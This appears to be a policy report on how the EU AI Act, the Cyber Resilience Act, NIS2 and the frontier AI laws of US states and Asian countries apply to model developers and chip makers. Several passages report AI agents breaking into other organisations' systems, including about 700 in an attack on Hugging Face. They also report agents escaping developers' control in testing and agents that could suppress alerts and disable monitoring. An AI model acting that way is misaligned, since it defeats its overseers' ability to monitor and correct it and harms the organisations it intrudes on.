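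Small developers whose models are trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have much less to do. If writing a copyright policy and a training summary takes one person three months, it costs €50,000 at the same salary. That can be a lot for a start-up, though small organisations have written some of the best training summaries. The Omnibus extended some reliefs for small and medium-sized businesses, such as simplified technical documents, to companies somewhat above the usual size limit.

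### Models that arrive late in the EU

Europeans have sometimes had to wait for AI products or go without them. In 2024, Meta barred companies based in the EU from using the versions of its Llama models that can interpret images, and Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU. But both decisions came before the Act's duties for models applied. Meta was in a privacy law dispute over training on Europeans' data, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms.

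These cases show that European regulation as a whole can delay a product, but not how much delay the AI Act adds. Other governments can also interrupt access. Cornelißen cites the American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how suddenly a model can become unavailable.

A useful study would compare release dates in the EU and elsewhere before and after August 2025, and record the reason for each gap. It would need to separate releases limited for security reasons, such as the first stage of GPT-6 Astra, from decisions to avoid European law. Basic data is also missing. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

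### The case for delay and the case that little has changed

In July 2025 more than 40 large European businesses signed a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. Kaplan cited the letter when Meta refused to sign the Code, and predicted that the Code would "throttle" the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back companies that want to build on them. His statement, as PPC Land quotes it, includes no cost figure or example of a cancelled product, though his prediction may prove right for some companies. The open letter of November 2026 argues the opposite, that stronger enforcement would benefit European companies. It is also advocacy, and Uuk's summary of it includes no figures either.

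Companies had a better argument about timing. The model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission received the finished Code only on 10 July and published its guidelines on 18 July. A developer could hardly redesign its risk assessment in three weeks. However, the Commission could not impose fines until a year after the duties began, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, whose providers were still waiting for standards.

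The opposing case is that the Code mostly describes what careful developers already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower development. Soares reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. Companies that want to slow down have a weak case against two months of testing.

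This argument is stronger on the cost of the rules than on their benefits. If the duties only repeat existing practice, they add little cost, but existing practice did not prevent three leading companies' agents from entering other organisations' systems. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that present safeguards are "entirely inadequate". The parts of the Code that go further, such as outside evaluation of every systemic risk and fixed deadlines for incident reports, are therefore the most likely to add both cost and safety. The AI Office could most usefully collect figures on these parts, by asking signatories how many staff hours each one took and what problems it uncovered.

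## What EU law requires of chip and hardware makers

Article 2 of the AI Act lists who the law applies to: providers, deployers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives, manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their product, and people affected by AI. A company that only designs chips is not on the list. If a customer uses the company's chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the customer has to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Act doesn't require the chip designer to ask what the chips are for, although export rules may.

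A chip company has duties under the AI Act when it does more than sell general-purpose chips, but EU cybersecurity law applies to the chips themselves.

### One company in three roles

Suppose a Californian company designs an AI chip and sells it to server makers. A European firm then builds the chip into a medical scanner whose software marks possible tumours. If medical device law requires an outside assessment of the scanner, it is a high-risk AI system, and Article 25 requires the chip company, as a supplier, to have a written agreement with the scanner's manufacturer.

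The Act does not specify what such an agreement should say about a chip. The manufacturer has to show that its scanner is accurate and robust, so it could reasonably ask for a list of the chip's known faults, the error rate of its memory, and advance notice of driver updates. A new driver can change how the chip rounds numbers, which shifts the AI's output slightly, and a borderline tumour may then fall below the threshold for marking.

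It is less clear how far up the supply chain this duty goes. A recruitment tool also runs on chips, but its provider usually rents them from a cloud company and has no contract with the chip designer. Article 25 covers components "used or integrated in" a high-risk AI system, which could be read to include every processor in the data centre. A more practical reading is that the tool's provider makes its agreement with the cloud company, which passes on the chip designer's published documentation. The EU's AI Omnibus lets the provider of an ordinary AI system avoid helping customers by stating clearly that they must not turn it into a high-risk one, but it contains no such option for component suppliers.

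The company takes on a second role if it sells its own scanner. Under Article 25(3), a manufacturer counts as the provider of a high-risk AI system if that system is a safety component of a regulated product sold under the manufacturer's name. The company would then have all the provider's duties. The Omnibus makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under medical device law, so the company would not need a separate AI assessment. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equivalent protection.

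The Omnibus also helps makers of wireless devices. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as radio interference, that assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk.

In its third role, the company publishes a language model to show what its chips can do, and has the same duties as any other model developer.

| What the company does | Role under the AI Act | Main duties | Start date |
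|---|---|---|---|
| Sells chips to server makers | None | None | None |
| Supplies the chip for another firm's scanner | Supplier of a component | Written agreement on information and technical access | 2 August 2028 |
| Sells its own scanner with AI inside | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Risk management, data quality, logs, conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Publishes a language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; more above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 |

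The Act also affects chip designers through their customers. Developers that follow the Code of Practice need dedicated security chips for their encryption keys and, where appropriate, trusted execution environments for their models, and they depend on chip designers for both.

### Which chips the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". Legal summaries differ on whether a processor is one. Morrison Foerster's *Cybersecurity at the Core* states that semiconductors themselves are not, but that the law covers chips sold separately for use in such products. The only processors listed in the regulation's annexes are those with security functions, which could suggest that the law covers no others.

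The term "product with digital elements" covers hardware components that a company places on the market separately, and hardware includes any part of an electronic system that can process, store or transmit digital data. The product's intended or foreseeable use must also include a data connection to a device or network, which can be indirect, through a larger system. A graphics processor that exchanges data with the rest of a server meets these conditions, whether or not it has security functions.

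The European Commission interprets the law the same way. Its *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give integrated circuits as an example of a covered product, as does its final guidance of July 2026, which the law firm Lewis Silkin quotes. Neither document is binding, but both follow the wording of the regulation. The list of security-related processors only identifies chips that need a stricter assessment. For an AI chip, Morrison Foerster's reading leads to the same result, because such a chip can only be used in a connected machine.

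A more important question for a chip designer is who places what on the EU market:

- **It sells chips to a server maker in the EU.** The chip is a product in its own right, and the designer is its manufacturer even if a factory in Taiwan makes it.
- **It sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which exports finished servers to the EU.** The server is the product, and the server maker is responsible for it. The law requires the server maker to check that components do not weaken the server's security, so the chip designer will receive questions and contract terms instead of direct duties.
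- **It designs chips only for its own data centres.** It supplies no chip to anyone, so the Act does not cover the chip. Customers rent computing power, which is a service under the NIS2 directive, described below.
- **It offers drivers or programming tools for download.** This software can be a product with digital elements too, even if the company sells no chips directly in the EU.

Medical devices and some vehicles are exempt because they have their own rules. Morrison Foerster advises chip makers that want to rely on these exemptions to limit the customer by contract to the exempt use. The Californian company sells the same chip for servers and scanners, so the chip has to comply anyway.

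### Security by design and years of updates

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer must begin with a documented assessment of the cybersecurity risks and use it from planning to maintenance. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that the company's willingness to accept risk and the cost of a fix do not determine how much security is enough. For an AI chip in a shared data centre, an obvious risk is that one customer reads data another customer left in the chip's memory.

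*The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, divides the requirements in Annex I of the regulation into properties the product must have and processes the manufacturer must run. The product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must also protect its data and software from unauthorised access and changes. After the sale, the manufacturer must look for vulnerabilities, fix them without delay, and normally provide security updates free of charge.

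Support must last at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If customers can expect to use the product for more than five years, the support period must be longer too. If the company sells a chip from January 2028 to December 2030, it must support units sold in the last month until at least December 2035. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, so an update released in December 2035 must stay available until at least December 2045.

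A company can keep selling a chip it designed before the law applies. According to Orrick, the company must carry out the risk assessment but need not redesign the chip if its existing protections are good enough. Units on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later.

If the Cyber Resilience Act also covers a high-risk AI system, meeting that Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. For example, a company that makes cameras with built-in software for identifying people from a distance could use the same security evidence for both laws, as long as its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act requires.

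### The features that meet these requirements

The regulation describes results and leaves the technology to the manufacturer. For a chip, the most important feature is secure boot, which ensures that only approved firmware runs. Firmware is the built-in software that controls the chip. A typical design works like this:

1. At the factory, the company stores a cryptographic hash of its public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
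2. The company signs each version of the firmware with the matching private key.
3. When the chip starts, a small permanent program checks the signature before it runs the firmware. That firmware checks the next piece of software in the same way.
4. A counter in the chip records the lowest version it may accept. An attacker therefore cannot reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

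This protection has two weak points. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious firmware that every chip will accept, so the manufacturer should keep the key in dedicated hardware, require several employees to approve each signature, and build in a way to switch to a second key. The other weak point is that no update can correct a mistake in the permanent program. The manufacturer may be able to reduce the danger in later software, but otherwise it may have to withdraw or recall the chips.

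A chip also needs a safe way to install updates. Many devices keep two copies of their firmware and write the new version over the inactive one. If the power fails during the update, the chip starts from the old copy. A data-centre operator may still postpone the update because restarting thousands of chips interrupts a training run. The manufacturer can make updating easier by releasing security fixes separately from new functions, so the operator doesn't have to test both at once.

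The law requires a type, batch or serial number on the product or, if that isn't possible, on its packaging or an accompanying document. Beyond this requirement, many chips contain a unique secret key. A server can check that a chip is the unit the manufacturer certified by sending it a random number to sign with this key, a test that a copied serial number would not pass. The same key can support attestation, which regulators might one day use to check developers' claims.

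The manufacturer also has to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in each product. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used encryption library, the company can search its lists for every firmware version that contains the library instead of potentially having to examine each version separately. The regulation defines the list in terms of software, so it does not have to include the circuit designs that chip companies license from one another. A flaw in a licensed design can affect several companies' chips, so a careful designer would keep a similar list of those designs.

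### When the company can assess its own chip

Before selling a chip, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment and attach the CE marking. The type of chip determines whether it can do this alone:

| Class | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Processors outside the categories below | By the manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers and custom chips with security functions | By the manufacturer if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise by an outside body |
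| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | By an outside body, or through an EU cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | Secure elements such as those in bank cards | As for class II, unless the Commission makes a certificate compulsory |

AI chips are hard to place in this table. The European Commission's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) describes a class I microprocessor as one that carries out "central processing functions" and has security features meant to protect more than the chip itself, such as a trusted execution environment. A server's main processor with such an environment clearly fits. A graphics processor does not normally do the central processing. It might instead count as an application-specific integrated circuit, but that is a chip designed for one function or application, and a graphics processor can run many kinds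 of program.

The chip's security features can also affect its class. If secure boot protects only the chip's own firmware, the chip probably belongs in the default class. If the chip encrypts customers' data and proves to other machines what software it is running, it protects more than itself, and its designers should prepare for class I or record carefully why it does not apply.

A product's class depends on its core functionality, not on the class of any one part. The European Commission's *Technical description of product categories* (2025) gives the example of a news app with a built-in browser, which is still a news app. Likewise, a class I processor does not put the server containing it in class I. The document distinguishes tamper-resistant chips from others by their AVA_VAN level, an international rating of how strong an attack a product can resist.

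Self-assessment in class I also depends on standards that are not yet available. The class I standard, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026), is still a draft. The draft for class II, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), is expected to be published on 10 February 2027, ten months before the main duties begin. If the class I standard is late, a manufacturer that planned to assess its own processor will need an outside body to do it. Its competitors will need one too, so it should request an appointment before it knows whether the standard will be late.

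### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

One part of the law has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a single online platform (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Each report goes to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

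Suppose the chip company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 11 January 2027 that criminals are using a flaw in its firmware, and it has a fix ready on 1 February. With the time limits in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), its schedule is:

| Report | Time limit | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 12 January, 9 a.m. |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 14 January, 9 a.m. |
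| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix is available | 15 February |

For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. A Californian company without an EU office normally reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, the country depends on where its importers are, or its distributors if it has no importers, or its users if it has neither. The company should work this out in advance, because the 24-hour deadline leaves little time to count customers by country.

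A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw on their own server does not trigger the deadline. The definition of a severe incident is broader and includes events that could lead to malicious code in a product. If an intruder steals a company's firmware signing key, the company must report the theft even if nobody has attacked a chip yet.

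Lewis Silkin notes that a manufacturer must also report an exploited vulnerability in another company's component if attackers can exploit it in the manufacturer's own product. If attackers exploit a flaw in a popular AI chip, the designer and every server maker whose machines are exposed could therefore have to report it. Manufacturers that find a flaw in a component must tell the component's maker and share any fix they develop. This should help the chip designer learn of attacks it cannot see itself.

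The reporting duty also covers older products, even after their support period ends. If criminals exploit a chip sold in 2022 today, its designer must report the attack, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not require the designer to repair the chip. The authorities can still warn users.

National market surveillance authorities, not the AI Office, enforce the law. According to Morrison Foerster, the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can also ban or recall products. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €500 million, compared with €600 million under the AI Act's rules for model providers. A chip designer with almost no duties under the AI Act can therefore face a fine of similar size for insecure firmware.

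### NIS2 and the company behind the chip

The NIS2 directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, concerns the security of a company's own networks and operations. Morrison Foerster says it covers manufacturers of computer and electronic products, including semiconductors, if they do business in the EU and have at least 50 employees or pass a financial threshold of €10 million. The directive applies to chip makers regardless of which products their chips go into.

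These companies must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents. If thieves copy a chip's blueprints from an office server, the company may have to report the theft under NIS2, but the Cyber Resilience Act applies only if the theft also endangers the product. The Commission's criteria for a significant incident at cloud companies and other digital services include the loss of trade secrets or a financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip manufacturer can use these criteria only as a guide, because they weren't written for it.

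Many AI chip companies design chips but pay other firms to make them. It is uncertain whether NIS2 treats these companies as "manufacturers", and the answer may differ between countries. They will probably face similar demands either way, because covered manufacturers must manage the risks from their suppliers. Morrison Foerster expects the strictest contract terms to apply to suppliers with access to sensitive design data, including chip design companies.

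NIS2 requires member states to set the maximum fine for "important entities", the category that normally includes chip manufacturers, at no less than €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Managers can also be personally liable. Each member state has to pass its own law to implement the directive, and by December 2025, more than a year after the deadline, just over half had done so. A company with sites in several member states therefore has to check each national law.

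### Energy rules stop at the server and the data centre

EU energy law sets no efficiency limit for AI chips. The ecodesign rules for servers, Regulation (EU) 2019/424, set minimum efficiencies for power supplies and limit how much electricity many ordinary servers use when idle. As adopted in 2019, they exempt high-performance computing servers from the idle limit and the overall efficiency test. The definition of these servers mentions deep learning, so the machines that train large models can be largely exempt from the limits that concern their processors.

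The same regulation requires server makers to offer security updates for firmware until at least eight years after they sell the last unit of a model, three years more than the minimum in the Cyber Resilience Act. Server makers cannot fix a chip designer's firmware on their own, so they have good reason to ask the designer for eight years of support as well.

Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, a data centre's operator must report figures such as energy and water use each year if the centre's installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. About 50 of the eight-chip servers in the earlier energy example, at 10 kilowatts each, would reach that threshold, and the training run in that example used 1,024. The reported figures would help a model developer that has to estimate training energy for the AI Act.

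### What the June 2026 proposals would add

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed two further laws. Neither is in force, and both need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council.

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would replace the Chips Act of 2023, which was meant to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The share is still below 10%, and the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. The proposal would mainly offer companies support:

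- **Design and production.** Strategic projects could receive public and private money for advanced chip design. The highest priority would be a factory for AI chips and other semiconductors, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033.
- **Public contracts.** Authorities that buy equipment for essential services or critical infrastructure could consider security of supply as well as price.
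- **Security checks.** Alongside the new law, a risk assessment would examine chips in public contracts for certain critical sectors. It would cover technical flaws and "non-technical factors", which in EU policy often include a foreign government's influence over a supplier.
- **Information in a shortage.** After an alert about supplies, the Commission could ask individual companies for information. Companies that already share data through a planned industry platform would not have to answer.

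For the Californian company, the last three points could matter more than the subsidies. Even if its chip met every requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act, the company could lose a public contract because the buyer considers US supplies unreliable.

Parliament's industry committee is responsible for the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), published on 20 November, finds that the Commission's impact assessment only briefly covers how the proposal fits with other EU policies. This gap matters to chip makers because they would face a new security assessment just as the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect.

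The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act addresses the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud and AI companies. It would affect chip designers mostly through their customers. The Commission expects it to create demand for advanced AI chips by encouraging new data centres. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several European organisations support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about access to the European cloud market. If the final law favours European cloud companies, an American chip designer could still sell to them, but it might lose orders from the large American cloud companies that buy its chips for their European data centres.

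## How other governments regulate model developers

Outside the EU, the laws aimed at developers of the most capable models mostly require disclosure. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents. South Korea imposes safety duties for very large AI systems. All four use a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. China has no compute threshold, and its authorities check a public AI service's outputs before the service launches.

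### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward this threshold, so the law applies to a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year.

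The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

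Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering points such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers have three further duties:

- **A public framework.** It describes how the company sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. The company reviews it every year and publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
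- **Risk summaries.** The transparency report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- **Reports on internal use.** The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months.

The last duty covers models that the company may never release, where EU law is unclear.

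A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event qualify. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

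SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for managing these risks. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections cover risks from all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below 10^26 FLOP.

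The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine under it for breaching them. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own published framework, which makes the framework enforceable but also gives the company a reason to promise little in it.

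*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own safeguards and giving the state the means to check their claims. The report also says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Because the law defines an incident so narrowly, the state could go a long time without receiving a compulsory report.

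### What California changed in 2026

California supplemented SB 53 in 2026 with two bills on independent checks, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

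On 18 November the state government went further and recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommended baseline standards set by the state and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Developers do not have to follow these proposals yet. The 10^26 threshold could also change, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update it.

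### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Older summaries of the act may be out of date. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version has no third-party audit requirement or whistleblower protections, and that its fines are lower than those in the original proposal.

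The rewritten text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions word for word, including the $500 million revenue test. The main differences are:

- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. California asks only how the company approaches it.
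- A large developer needs a current disclosure statement, filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names its owners and contacts, and the company pays a share of the office's costs.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's list of duties may grow without a new law.

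Illinois followed on 7 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. Its 72-hour deadline is the same as New York's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the same maximum penalties. Illinois also strengthened the rules on internal reports by whistleblowers.

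The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, introduces a compulsory annual audit for large developers, starting on 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised in its framework without judging whether the tests were difficult enough.

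### Can Washington override the state laws?

So far, the federal government has not overridden state AI laws. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order aimed at curbing them, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. But the order cannot itself override a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

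Members of Congress drafted two such acts in 2026. In June a bipartisan pair of House members proposed overriding state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

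Neither draft had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced, so developers should expect the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on time.

Even with the House wording, people could still dispute which state laws it covers. SB 53 plainly targets the development of AI models, unlike a general law against misleading customers. If the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as theirs, all three states can accept compliance with those rules in place of their own reporting duty. New York would still require a copy of each report.

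### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two legal grounds for the suit, both much older and broader than SB 53.

The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

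The second is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. States have used this doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids. Bonta argues that developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards puts critical infrastructure and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This looks like the harder claim to prove because most of the harm he warns of has not happened, although Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

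OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being singled out, but this does not address the claim that its public statements were misleading.

The state wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices, make the defendants give up any profits from them, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The size of the fine will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack counted as one, the fine would be $1.75 million per defendant. If a million people saw a misleading statement and the court counted each of them, it would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

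A case about the break-in alone would have been difficult to bring under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The most promising route would be the rule on models that deceive their developer. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI later discovered that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That is closer to what SB 53 describes, but the state would have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

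### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Three parts of the law matter to developers, and only one depends on compute.

**High-performance AI.** Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under Article 32, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The EU's similar duties started five months before Korea's, although Korean officials called their law the first of its kind, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

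South Korea's duties for high-impact AI depend on how a system is used, much like the EU's high-risk rules. The uses listed in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, include assessing school pupils. A company must protect users, provide for human oversight, keep records of its safety measures and be able to explain the system's results. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

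**Generative AI.** Providers must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and label its output, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. This applies to services of any size. The government's draft decree of September 2025 waives the duty if a company uses the AI only internally or if the service is obviously AI (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*).

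Large foreign companies must also have a representative in South Korea, and a law firm can fill this role, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Act has no fixed deadline for incident reports and no special protection for whistleblowers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. An order to stop or correct a service is a far more serious risk for a large developer than the fine.

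### China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad and start-ups' small chatbots, but not to research or internal use. A company that trains a very large model has no duties under them if it keeps the model private.

If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The authorities review the application before launch. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, shows what the assessment involves:

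1. The provider compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination to content that undermines state power or the socialist system.
2. Testers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.
4. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer, including questions on China's political system and history.

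Because of the fourth test, a chatbot has to answer some political questions in ways the authorities accept, so a provider cannot pass by making it refuse all such questions. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025.

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. Generated content normally needs a label that people can see or hear, and files need metadata identifying the provider. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

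A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The Interim Measures on generative AI set no deadline in hours for this, but separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require an ordinary network operator to report a larger incident within four hours. The Interim Measures let users complain to the authorities but do not specifically protect developers' staff. Penalties come mostly from other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases, and the authorities can suspend a service or block a foreign one.

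### Japan, the United Kingdom and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the Act has no fines.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Developers have to follow existing law, such as data protection and online safety rules. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers.

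India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary, but two other sets of rules bind companies. Since February 2026, online services that let users create realistic synthetic media have had to label it. Directions from India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, require companies to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours.

### The duties side by side

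| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Main documents | Incident deadline | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models presumed to have systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, framework and Model Report for the AI Office; public training summary | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| California | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Public framework and transparency report; summaries on internal use | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
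| New York | As in California | As in California, plus disclosure statement | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois | As in California | As in New York, plus annual audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| South Korea | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP; labels for all generative services | Results of safety measures, for the ministry | None fixed | 30 million won | January 2026 |
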